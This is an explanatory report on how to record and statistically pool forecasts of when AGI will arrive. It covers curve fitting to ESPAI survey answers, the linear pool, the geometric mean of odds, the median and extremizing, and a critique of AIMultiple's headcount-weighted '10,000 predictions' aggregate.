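- Store a vague range as an interval, and leave the probability blank if the speaker didn't give one.

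Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave at least four forecasts in 2026. Dilmegani reports the January one, and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports the other three, the last from an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*.

| When | What Hassabis said | How to store it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Roughly a 50% chance by the end of the decade | 50% by the end of 2030 |
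| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031, no number |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year at most | June 2029 to June 2031, or a year wider at each end, no probability |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029, no probability |

Only the October row should enter the pool. Entering all four rows would count Hassabis four times. The average, using the midpoints of the ranges, would be mid-2030, more than a year after the midpoint of his most recent statement.

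The change from January to October is hard to measure because the October statement didn't include a probability. If "two to three years" means even odds, Hassabis's 50% year moved one to two years earlier. If it means he'd be surprised not to see AGI by late 2029, his probability for that date rose from under 50% to perhaps 90%. The analyst can calculate the pooled forecast once with each reading.

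Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including original thought. His proposed test, described in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), is to give an AI only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it can derive Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that the company would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of the year, but he uses OpenAI's definition, under which AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", which can reliably do the cognitive tasks an average person can do. If an analyst lists these dates without the definitions, Altman and Hassabis seem to disagree by two or three years about the speed of progress, when they may mostly disagree about what counts as AGI.

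Intervals also keep information that a single date would lose. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted 5 to 20 years "without much confidence". Recording this as 2028 to 2043 preserves his uncertainty, while recording only the midpoint, 2035, makes the forecast look too precise. The date of a statement also matters because lists can retain old predictions. Dilmegani's list still includes a prediction of 2040 from Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, who died in 2019.

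### A database of old predictions

Researchers tried this kind of coding more than a decade ago. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions from a collection commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong describes reading extracts from the papers to interpret phrases like "within thirty years", which might be a range or a deadline. He used only dates that someone had predicted, or the midpoint of a range. He included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207 as a non-expert forecast, but noted that he no longer stood by it.

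The most common predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Armstrong's summary, *AI timeline predictions*, found no evidence that people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own expected lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared experts with non-experts incorrectly because of errors in how they built and read a spreadsheet. Grace (2016) identified the errors in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their paper is therefore no evidence that experts know nothing special about AI timelines, although it doesn't show that they do.

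After modifying the dataset, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that people who made public statements predicted earlier dates than demographically similar people who answered surveys. This fits the field's history. Most computer scientists in a 1970s survey didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, while the known public predictions of that era named dates that have since passed. The dataset appears to include that survey as a single prediction, although it covered far more people than those public predictions did.

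### Who gets quoted, and why that may be all right

A list of public predictions can include only people who name a date. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who wants to retire the term AGI, appears on Dilmegani's page but not among the 14 numbered forecasts, because he gives no date. At least eight of those 14 people have run, co-founded or financed companies with a stake in AI. Dilmegani says it is to be expected that entrepreneurs are more optimistic than researchers, since entrepreneurs benefit from interest in AI.

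A commenter on *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. This forecast is more complete than most from company heads because it includes a deadline and a probability, but journalists don't quote anonymous commenters. The same commenter complained that people who expect AGI soon cite experts such as Hassabis but ignore where those experts disagree with them.

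Incentives can bias executives' statements about AGI in either direction. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has suggested 10% economic growth in the developed world as a sign of AGI. Dilmegani points out that he had a reason to prefer a distant milestone, because AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive partnership with OpenAI. (Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggers anything in the companies' agreement.) A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suggested comparing what executives say with their companies' revenue projections, and thought that Anthropic's projection of $34.5 billion for 2027 looked far too small for a world with AGI. This is a clever but fairly weak check, because companies may give investors cautious figures and a new technology can take years to earn money.

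One good reply to these objections is that company insiders have used models that nobody else has seen. When Altman forecasts what OpenAI will have by the end of the year, he knows things that a survey respondent can't. This advantage should be largest for forecasts about the next year or so and shrink for later ones, because nobody has seen the models of 2030. It also doesn't help if the insiders are just repeating one another.

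The other reply is that anyone can score a public statement later. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores what it calls "the loudest public predictions". By August it had settled five of its 12 forecasts and counted only one as correct, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A selection of loud predictions can't show how accurate the speakers are in general, but all four misses were too early, whereas the forecasts that Todd checked were too late. If public figures tend to be too early and surveys too late, including some public statements could bring the pooled date closer to the truth. Five settled predictions are weak evidence of that pattern, so the statements should get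 only a small weight.

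## How are whole probability distributions combined?

To pool forecasts year by year, an analyst needs each source's probability for every year, but each ESPAI respondent gave only three points on a curve.

### From three answers to a curve

ESPAI's organisers fill in the rest with the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Two numbers determine a gamma curve: a shape k and a scale θ, in years. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

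F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

Here p₁ is the respondent's first probability, t₁ is the matching number of years, and so on. The organisers have used this method since the survey's first wave, which they described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Before fitting the 2023 curves, Grace and colleagues corrected answers that gave a calendar year, such as "2033", instead of a number of years. They also removed answers in which the probability fell as time passed, a mistake 196 people made.

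A gamma curve fits typical answers well. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those times, so replacing these answers with the curve would barely change them.

A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't always match a respondent's three answers. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 150, perhaps because they think current methods will either succeed soon or lead nowhere. The best-fitting gamma curve matches the 5-year and 10-year answers and passes 99% by year 30. It therefore gives almost no chance to a wait longer than 150 years, where the respondent gave 10%, but this mismatch adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error.

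Adamczewski found fits like this in the real data. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%, with odds 777 times as high. In the worst cases the curve was far from the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% one. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor, and he attributes this to the squared error, which treats a gap of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%. He prefers the log loss, which adds up −[p log F(t) + (1 − p) log(1 − F(t))] over the three answers, where p is the respondent's probability for time t and F(t) is the curve's. This loss grows without limit if the curve approaches 100% where the respondent said 90%, which keeps the fit from straying that far from the answer.

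A gamma curve also reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent a respondent's belief that the event may never happen. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that this probably makes the curves from their 2019 survey of AI researchers too steep. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), another survey that fitted gamma curves, some participants commented that they had used extreme answers to mean "never". One remedy is to multiply the curve by the person's probability that the event will ever happen, much as multiplying by 0.8 converted LEAP's conditional forecast.

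An analyst who wanted the answer to one question in one format could report the raw answers without fitting curves. But combining ESPAI's fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers requires complete curves.

### Rules for merging curves

Let F₁(t) to Fₙ(t) be the curves from n sources, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. These are the main ways to merge them:

- The linear pool averages the probabilities for each year: F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t).
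- The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, oᵢ = Fᵢ(t)/(1 − Fᵢ(t)), multiplies them as o = o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and converts the result back: F(t) = o/(1 + o). This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.
- The median of probabilities takes the middle value of F₁(t) to Fₙ(t) for each year.
- Averaging years works across the graph instead of up and down it. If Tᵢ(p) is the year in which source i's curve reaches probability p, the pooled year is T(p) = w₁T₁(p) + … + wₙTₙ(p).

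ESPAI's published curves are linear pools. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds differ most when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%, as an example of Adamczewski's with two equally weighted forecasts shows:

| Forecasts | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the top row, the forecasts of 1% and 10% correspond to odds of 1/99 and 1/9. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of their product, 1/891, which is 0.0335. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.0335/1.0335, or 3.2%. Lowering the 1% forecast to 0.1% barely changes the linear pool but cuts the probability from the geometric mean by about two thirds.

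The differences are larger for whole distributions. Suppose forecaster A has a bell-shaped distribution centred on 2035 and forecaster B has a wider one centred on 2065.

| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Forecaster B | 2050 | 2065 | 2080 |
| Linear pool | 2032 | 2042 | 2075 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2036 | 2042 | 2047 |
| Averaging years | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |

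The linear pool preserves the disagreement between A and B. It rises quickly in the 2030s, almost stops in the 2040s and rises again in the 2060s. Averaging the years puts 80% of the probability between 2040 and 2060, a period to which A gives 10% and B gives 32%. The geometric mean of odds reaches 90% in 2047, when B's own probability is only 6%, because A's curve is by then at 99.9%, and those odds of about 1,000 to 1 outweigh B's doubts. The 99.9% comes from the bell shape that the analyst chose for A's curve, not from A, so under this rule the pooled forecast can depend heavily on a part of the curve that nobody was asked about.

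The linear pool and the average of years have the same mean, 2050 in this example, but the average of years always has the narrower distribution. The 2013 paper *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proved this and argued that the narrower curve may be the better forecast, citing economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) found less support for averaging years in 49 studies of expert judgment. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the averaged curves were accurate in 28 of the studies at the 5% level, and in 15 of those at the 0.1% level. Cooke's result seems the better guide for AI timelines, because economists forecast GDP every quarter and soon learn how wrong they were, while people forecasting the arrival of advanced AI get no such feedback. Averaging years also lets a few answers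 of "never" dominate the result.

The median has neither problem, and it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but had no proof. The two methods agree for an odd number of rising curves because the median probability in 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the curves have reached 30% by 2050, which is also exactly when the median of the 30% years is 2050 or earlier. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves that they agree under certain conditions. It also shows that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are well calibrated and independent, which AI forecasters probably aren't.

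### Why 0% and 100% break the geometric mean of odds

A 0% forecast has odds of zero, and anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a single 0% forecast makes the pooled probability 0%, whatever the other forecasts are. A 100% forecast has infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 100%. If one respondent gives 0% and another gives 100%, the result is undefined.

Such answers are common in ESPAI. At least half of the people who estimated the chance of FAOL within 10 years said 0%, and at least 15% said 0% even for 50 years. Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. Adamczewski points out that this rounding turns a confident "yes" into certainty before an equally confident "no", because ordinary computer arithmetic can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ up to exactly 1.

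An analyst can keep a single 0% forecast from pulling the geometric mean of odds to zero by winsorizing, which means replacing every forecast beyond some limit with the limit. The choice of limit then largely determines the answer. If nine people say 20% and one says 0%, the linear pool gives 18%. The geometric mean of odds gives 15% if the analyst replaces the 0% with 1%, 10% with 0.01%, and 7% with 0.0001%. For the ESPAI data, Adamczewski found that a limit of about 1 in 10 roughly reproduces the linear pool. He thinks that limit is too severe, since the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% years, and he doesn't recommend winsorizing for a headline figure.

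### Which choices changed the ESPAI forecast

Adamczewski rebuilt the analysis of the 2023 survey and made four changes. He rated how much each one matters and how confident he was that it's an improvement:

| Change | Impact | Confidence that it's an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the middle half of respondents' curves | High, for understanding | Very high |
| Merge the task and occupation questions | High, for understanding | Moderate |
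| Take the median of the curves, not the mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Use flexible curves that pass through all three answers | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

He tried flexible curves, two other standard families (the Weibull and the generalised gamma) and the log loss, and the pooled curve changed surprisingly little. This may be because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why.

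The remaining changes moved the forecast a long way:

| Curve | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's merged curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 as the 50% year for occupations, where the published figure is 2116.)

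Merging the questions accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. For each question on its own, his settings gave about the same 50% year as the original method. An equal-weight linear pool of the two original curves would reach 50% around 2080 or a little earlier, so switching to the median also made little difference to the merged date.

The median greatly changed the late part of the curve. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either original curve, which no linear pool of the two could do. In 2110 the task curve is at 80% and the occupation curve at 50%, so their equal-weight linear pool is at 65%.

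The mean and median part ways when a few respondents are far from the rest. Early on, a minority who think the event is imminent pull the mean above the median. Later, a minority who think it is still remote pull the mean below. The raw answers about HLMI show this without any curve-fitting: the mean probability within 10 years was 18%, and the median was 10%. A 2025 survey about a different event, the first AI system with subjective experience, shows how the two rules cross over. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives both for its AI researchers:

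| Year | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 1% |
| 2030 | 23% | 10% |
| 2040 | 41% | 33% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 57% | 59% |

The two rules give the same 50% year, but one gives a probability for the next five years more than twice as high as the other. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their 2019 survey. They drew a single gamma curve using the median of respondents' k values and the median of their θ values. It was steeper than the linear pool, but the 50% year, 2060, was nearly the same.

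The median is a poor summary when opinion splits into two camps. Adamczewski found that for the years 2080 and 2100, one cluster of respondents gave FAOL a probability near zero and another gave it a probability near one. If 55% of people say 95% and 45% say 0%, the median is 95% and the mean is 52%. If one person in ten then switches from 95% to 0%, the median drops to 0% and the mean to 43%. The linear pool is safer for data like these. Adamczewski calls it a reasonable option and says he chose the median only because it gives the same result in both directions.

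### Rival theories and different information

Like AI forecasters, risk analysts rely on experts because hard data are scarce. *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) reviews methods for combining those experts' distributions. The right method depends on why the forecasts differ.

Sometimes they differ because they rest on rival theories. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that current methods will scale up to AGI, in which case the chance of AGI by 2040 is 80%, and that AGI needs several new discoveries, in which case the chance is 10%. The overall probability is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. This is a linear pool whose weights are the analyst's confidence in each theory, and it follows from the rules of probability. The geometric mean of odds would give 40%, which corresponds to nothing the analyst believes. (The research group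 Epoch AI uses a linear pool for models for this reason, but the geometric mean of odds for forecasters.)

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this case and adds an argument about consistency. In its example, put in terms of years, three forecasters divide the future into the years before 2040, the years from 2040 to 2069, and everything later, including never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. If the analyst pools the cumulative curves instead, the probability is 32.5% before 2040 and 67.5% before 2070, which leaves 35% for the middle period. The linear pool gives each period a third either way. Commenters replied that one can rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%. The author answered that the forecast for one period would then depend on whether anyone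 had asked about the others.

Combining odds makes more sense when some forecasters know more than others. One commenter simulated forecasters who watch the same evidence arrive but stop at different, random times. All start at 50%, and those who watch longer tend to end up further from it, so an extreme forecast is a sign of better information. In this simulation, averaging the logarithms of the odds usually beat averaging the probabilities.

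Another commenter used a lottery as a counterexample to the linear pool. Nine people put the chance that a ticket wins at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a very good investment. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. A reply applied the same numbers to whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here the tenth person is right, and the linear pool comes much closer to that answer. An analyst can't tell from the numbers alone which situation applies.

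The best evidence for combining odds comes from settled questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) scored several rules for combining forecasts on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The score below is the average of −log(probability given to the actual outcome), so lower is better.

| Rule | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
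| Mean of probabilities | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, made more extreme | 0.391 | 0.350 |

The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the linear pool, but giving recent forecasts more weight improved the linear pool by more than switching rules did. The questions were all settled within a few years, and the forecasters had an incentive to score well. The comparison is therefore a good reason to use the geometric mean of odds for next year's benchmark results, but a weaker reason to use it for a survey question about 2100, where quite a few people answer 0% or 100%.

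### Pushing the pooled forecast towards the extremes

Every rule so far gives a result between the lowest forecast and the highest, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start from a 50% chance of an event. Each finds separate evidence against it and moves to 25%. Each finding triples the odds against the event, so someone who knew both would put the odds at 9 to 1 against, a 10% chance.

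Researchers call this kind of adjustment extremizing. In terms of odds, with o₀ as the starting odds before anyone collected evidence, the formula is

log o = log o₀ + d × (average of log oᵢ − log o₀)

With d = 1 this is the geometric mean of odds, and a larger d pushes the result further from the starting point. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why this often helps. One reason is that people make random errors, and probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. Someone whose considered view is 97% can err far downwards but only three points upwards, so errors pull the average towards 50%, though they don't affect the median. The other reason is that sensible forecasters hedge because they know they are missing information, but a group has more information than each of its members.

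Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue on similar grounds that a weighted average of forecasts doesn't behave like a forecast based on their combined information, and so needs extremizing. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a formula of this type on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used rules. Sevilla recommends a factor d of about 1.73 for large groups, based on a theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden that assumes each additional forecaster adds less new information than the one before. Neyman, commenting on a draft, thought the factor should ultimately come from data.

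There are no such data for AI timelines, and the formula also needs a starting probability. If it is 50%, a d of 1.73 leaves 2047 as the year by which ESPAI gives HLMI a 50% chance, but lowers the chance of HLMI by 2031 from 20% to 8% and raises the chance by 2110 from 80% to 92%. LEAP's overall 40% chance of AGI by 2050 would become 33%. If the starting probability is 10%, the same 40% would become 71%, because 40% then counts as strong evidence for AGI. Nobody knows the right starting probability for a technology that has never existed. Sevilla got the best scores by starting from 36%, the share of the Metaculus questions that had resolved positively, but he could calculate that share only after the questions had resolved.

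The other problem is that AI forecasters share much of their evidence. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that shared evidence can reverse the adjustment. In the simplest version of their model, everyone starts at 50%, and an expert's probability is then (1 + favourable observations)/(2 + all observations). If expert 1 has seen two favourable observations and expert 2 has seen one favourable and one unfavourable, their forecasts are 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%.

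If the experts saw four different observations, three were favourable and the right pooled forecast is 4/6 = 67%. If they shared one observation, it must have been favourable, because expert 1 saw only favourable ones. There were then three observations, two of them favourable, and the right forecast is 3/5 = 60%. The average counted the shared observation twice, so the analyst should move the average back towards 50%.

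*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives a more optimistic result. In its model, the best amount of extremizing grows with the diversity of the experts' information, but some extremizing is more likely to help than hurt whenever their forecasts differ. The model assumes a known starting probability and well-calibrated experts, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar acknowledge that calibration may be unrealistic. Calibration looks especially doubtful for ESPAI respondents, whose 50% year moved by 17 years with the format of the question.

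People who forecast AI timelines read the same benchmark results, follow the same product launches and often read one another's forecasts. This resembles the simulation in which everyone watches the same evidence for different lengths of time, where its author saw no sense in extremizing. An analyst pooling ESPAI, LEAP and Metaculus should therefore not extremize the result. The linear pool is the best default because it can handle answers of 0% and 100% and doesn't depend on a starting probability. Its main weakness is that a confident minority can dominate its probabilities for the early years, so the analyst should report the median alongside it, especially for any claim about the next decade.

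## What goes wrong when one dataset is much larger than the rest?

The linear pool needs a weight for every source, and the easiest weight to find is the number of respondents. AI timeline surveys range from about 20 respondents to 2,778, so weighting them this way can produce a pooled forecast very close to the largest survey's.

The best-known attempt to pool all the forecasts comes from AIMultiple, a technology research firm. In the November 2026 version, AIMultiple claims to analyse "10,000 predictions" and concludes that AGI will arrive between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Dilmegani, the firm's principal analyst, publishes most of the underlying data, so anyone can check how the firm reached that total and date.

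### What the 10,000 predictions are

| Part of the total | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey participants | Over 6,000 | About 60% |
| Forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi | 3,900 | About 39% |
| Individual researchers and executives | 18 | 0.2% |

Three waves of ESPAI, with 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents, contribute 3,868 of the survey participants Dilmegani counts, or nearly two thirds. The 2023 wave alone contributes 46%. Dilmegani leaves out the 2024 wave, which had 1,580 respondents according to AI Impacts. Adding it would raise ESPAI's share to 72%.

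The 3,900 platform forecasts seem to come almost entirely from Metaculus. Dilmegani lists three current Metaculus questions, with 1,800, 180 and 1,900 participants, which add up to 3,880. Including the 1,100 people on Manifold would have taken the total to about 5,000. If the platform forecasts do come from Metaculus, one survey series and one website supply 78% of the 10,000 predictions. Someone who answered all three Metaculus questions also seems to count as three predictions.

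The survey total is harder to reproduce. Dilmegani counts 11 surveys but describes nine, which add up to 5,137 people, or 5,790 with LEAP's superforecasters and 601 members of the public. One of the missing surveys may be a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. An earlier version of the page counted it, although the organisers never asked its 475 respondents for an arrival date.

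The large number in the title makes the headline date look well supported, but most of the people it counts gave a much later one. Dilmegani reports that most of the surveys put the 50% year between 2047 and 2061, while the headline range ends in the early 2030s. Averaging the survey and Metaculus dates by headcount would give a year in the early 2040s.

### How the headline moved

| Version | Number in the title | Headline |
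|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,700 | Before the end of the century; majorities in all five surveys say before 2060 |
| May 2025 | 8,590 | Around 2040, according to current surveys |
| November 2026 | 10,000 | Late 2020s to early 2030s |

AIMultiple's 2024 version, *When will singularity happen?*, used five surveys. By May 2025, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* had added ESPAI's 2023 wave and 3,290 Metaculus forecasts, a number equal to the sum of the participants in four questions. The page gave 2040 for the 2023 wave, its only recent survey with a date near that year, but the published 50% year is 2047. The 2040 figure may come from the fixed-probabilities half of the sample.

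Journalists repeated the error and added to it. Dilmegani wrote that respondents expected human-level machines "until 2040". Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* said that the 2,778 scientists expected AGI "by 2040 at the latest", which turned a year with even odds into a deadline. The article also said that the analysis had cut 20 years off previous predictions, but the correct ESPAI figures fell by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

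By November 2026 Dilmegani had corrected the ESPAI date to 2047. The Metaculus date for the first general AI had moved from 2030 to 2033, and the one for a weaker version from 2026 to 2028. LEAP, the only new survey described, has a 50% year of 2050. These changes should have made the pooled date later, but the headline date moved about ten years earlier.

The headline estimate probably changed because it now follows a different part of the pool. Altman's entry moved from 2035 to 2026 and Hassabis's from 2035 to 2028 or 2029. An estimate based mainly on executives and platforms would be close to the new one. Dilmegani explains that the firm draws its graph by taking a weighted average within each category for each year, but gives no rule for combining the categories.

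The graph has a similar problem. In May 2026 a reader asked why scientists expected AGI in 2045 when surveyed in 2012, but in 2068 when surveyed in 2018. One of Dilmegani's colleagues suggested that researchers had come to appreciate how difficult general intelligence is. But the dates come from two surveys that asked different questions. The 2012 survey asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, and the 2018 survey about machines that could do 99% of paid tasks. Only one survey on the page dates from 2018, so it had all the weight for that year, and the line moved because the source changed.

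### Checking the entries against the originals

Several other entries are wrong or doubtful:

- **Müller and Bostrom.** Dilmegani lists 550 participants for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. That appears to be the number of people invited, of whom 170 replied.
- **Metaculus.** The May 2025 version records 1,474 people predicting 2030 "in 2020". Metaculus opened the question in 2020, but the median then was about 2070. Dilmegani seems to have attached the current forecast to the year the question opened.
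- **Samotsvety.** This team of forecasters has a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Dilmegani dates its forecast to January 2026, with a 10% chance of AGI in 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. It looks like the forecast that Epoch AI reviewed in January 2023.
- **Patrick Winston.** A reader pointed out in 2021 that Winston seemed to be joking. Winston had offered 20 years only if "forced into a corner, with a knife at my throat". Dilmegani agreed and reworded the entry, but the page still gives 2040.

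The date of the Samotsvety forecast matters because a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 would be a bold claim if a team made it in January 2026. Samotsvety made its forecast in January 2023, so the 10% covers almost four years, most of which have now passed without AGI.

AIMultiple's 2024 version also misread the Müller and Bostrom result. The typical respondent gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. AIMultiple reported that 10% of participants thought AGI likely by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, which mistakes one person's uncertainty for disagreement between people.

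These errors all make a headcount-weighted pool worse, but by very different amounts. Tripling the headcount of Müller and Bostrom's survey triples its influence, while Winston's joke has little effect because it is one prediction in 10,000.

### Six surveys, three answers

A smaller pool shows the effect of size more clearly. Each of these six surveys produced a 50% year for some version of human-level AI. The events differ, which would matter in a real forecast but doesn't affect the arithmetic. Ross Gruetzemacher ran the 2018 survey, published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey of AI researchers.

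| Survey | People | 50% year | Share of headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 7.8% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 16.3% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 61.3% |
| Gruetzemacher 2018 | 165 | 2068 | 3.6% |
| Zhang 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 6.5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 205 | 2050 | 4.5% |

Weighting the six surveys by headcount (4,534 people in total) gives an average date of 2052. Without the largest survey, the 2023 ESPAI wave, the average is eight years later, at 2060. Weighting all six equally gives 2058. The five smaller surveys have dates from 2050 to 2068.

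The inputs need some care. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059 for the 2022 wave, and Grace and colleagues later gave 2060. This hardly affects the result. Other choices matter more, and which ones matter depends on the weights:

| Change to the inputs | Headcount weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2052 | 2058 |
| Enter 2040 for ESPAI 2023, as Dilmegani did | 2048 | 2056 or 2057 |
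| Enter LEAP's unconditional 50% year, about 2057 | 2052 | 2059 |
| Use Gruetzemacher's date for 90% of tasks, 2043 | 2051 | 2053 or 2054 |
| Count only the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 | 2053 | 2058 |

Under headcount weighting, a seven-year mistake in the date for ESPAI 2023 moves the pooled date by more than four years, but a 25-year change to Gruetzemacher's date moves it by less than one. An analyst using headcounts should therefore check the largest source most carefully, while one using equal weights has to check them all.

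### Why more people don't remove a bias

Weighting surveys by their number of respondents is right only when they all use the same question and random samples of the same population, at about the same time. Sampling error is then the only error. A survey with n answers whose standard deviation is σ has a sampling variance of σ²/n. The most accurate average weights each survey by the inverse of this variance, n/σ², so the weights are proportional to n.

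Real surveys also have errors that don't shrink as n grows. They may reach an unusual group of people or use wording that pushes answers one way, and the whole profession may be mistaken. If b is the size of this bias, then

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 20 years and each survey is biased by 10 years. The typical error is 10.1 years for a survey of 205 people and 10.0 years for a survey of 2,778. The larger survey is about 1% more accurate, but weighting by number of respondents gives it almost 14 times the influence.

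A bias of 10 years is plausible. ESPAI's two question formats gave dates 17 years apart for HLMI, so at least one is 8.5 or more years from what respondents believed. With the same assumed standard deviation, the sampling error for 2,778 people is about 0.4 years.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out in 2018, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, how much damage an unrepresentative sample does. The error in a sample's average equals

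ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered, and ρ is the correlation between whether people answer and what their answer would be. A random sample keeps ρ very close to zero. In surveys where people choose whether to take part, even a tiny ρ greatly increases the error, because the square root is large when f is small. Meng's best-known example concerns polls before the 2016 US presidential election. The polls had about 2.3 million respondents combined, roughly 1% of eligible voters, and ρ was about −0.005 for Trump supporters. Their estimate of Trump's vote share was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 people.

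The same formula applies to ESPAI, whose response rate gives f = 0.15 and a square-root term of 2.4. If ρ is 0.05 and σ is 20 years, the average is off by about 2.4 years, and the 2,778 answers are about as accurate as a random sample of 70. That error corresponds to a gap of less than three years between the average respondent's forecast and the average non-respondent's. Nobody knows the true ρ, so this calculation only shows how small a gap is enough to cause an error of this size.

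When Grace (2024) presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern that surveys in general may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

The response rate has also fallen as the survey has grown. It was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and 15% in 2023.

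AI Impacts has a fairly good reply to the concern that its respondents were self-selected. Response rates were similar regardless of which logos and affiliations the invitation showed. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the social impact of advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction or similar, 5%, as everyone else.

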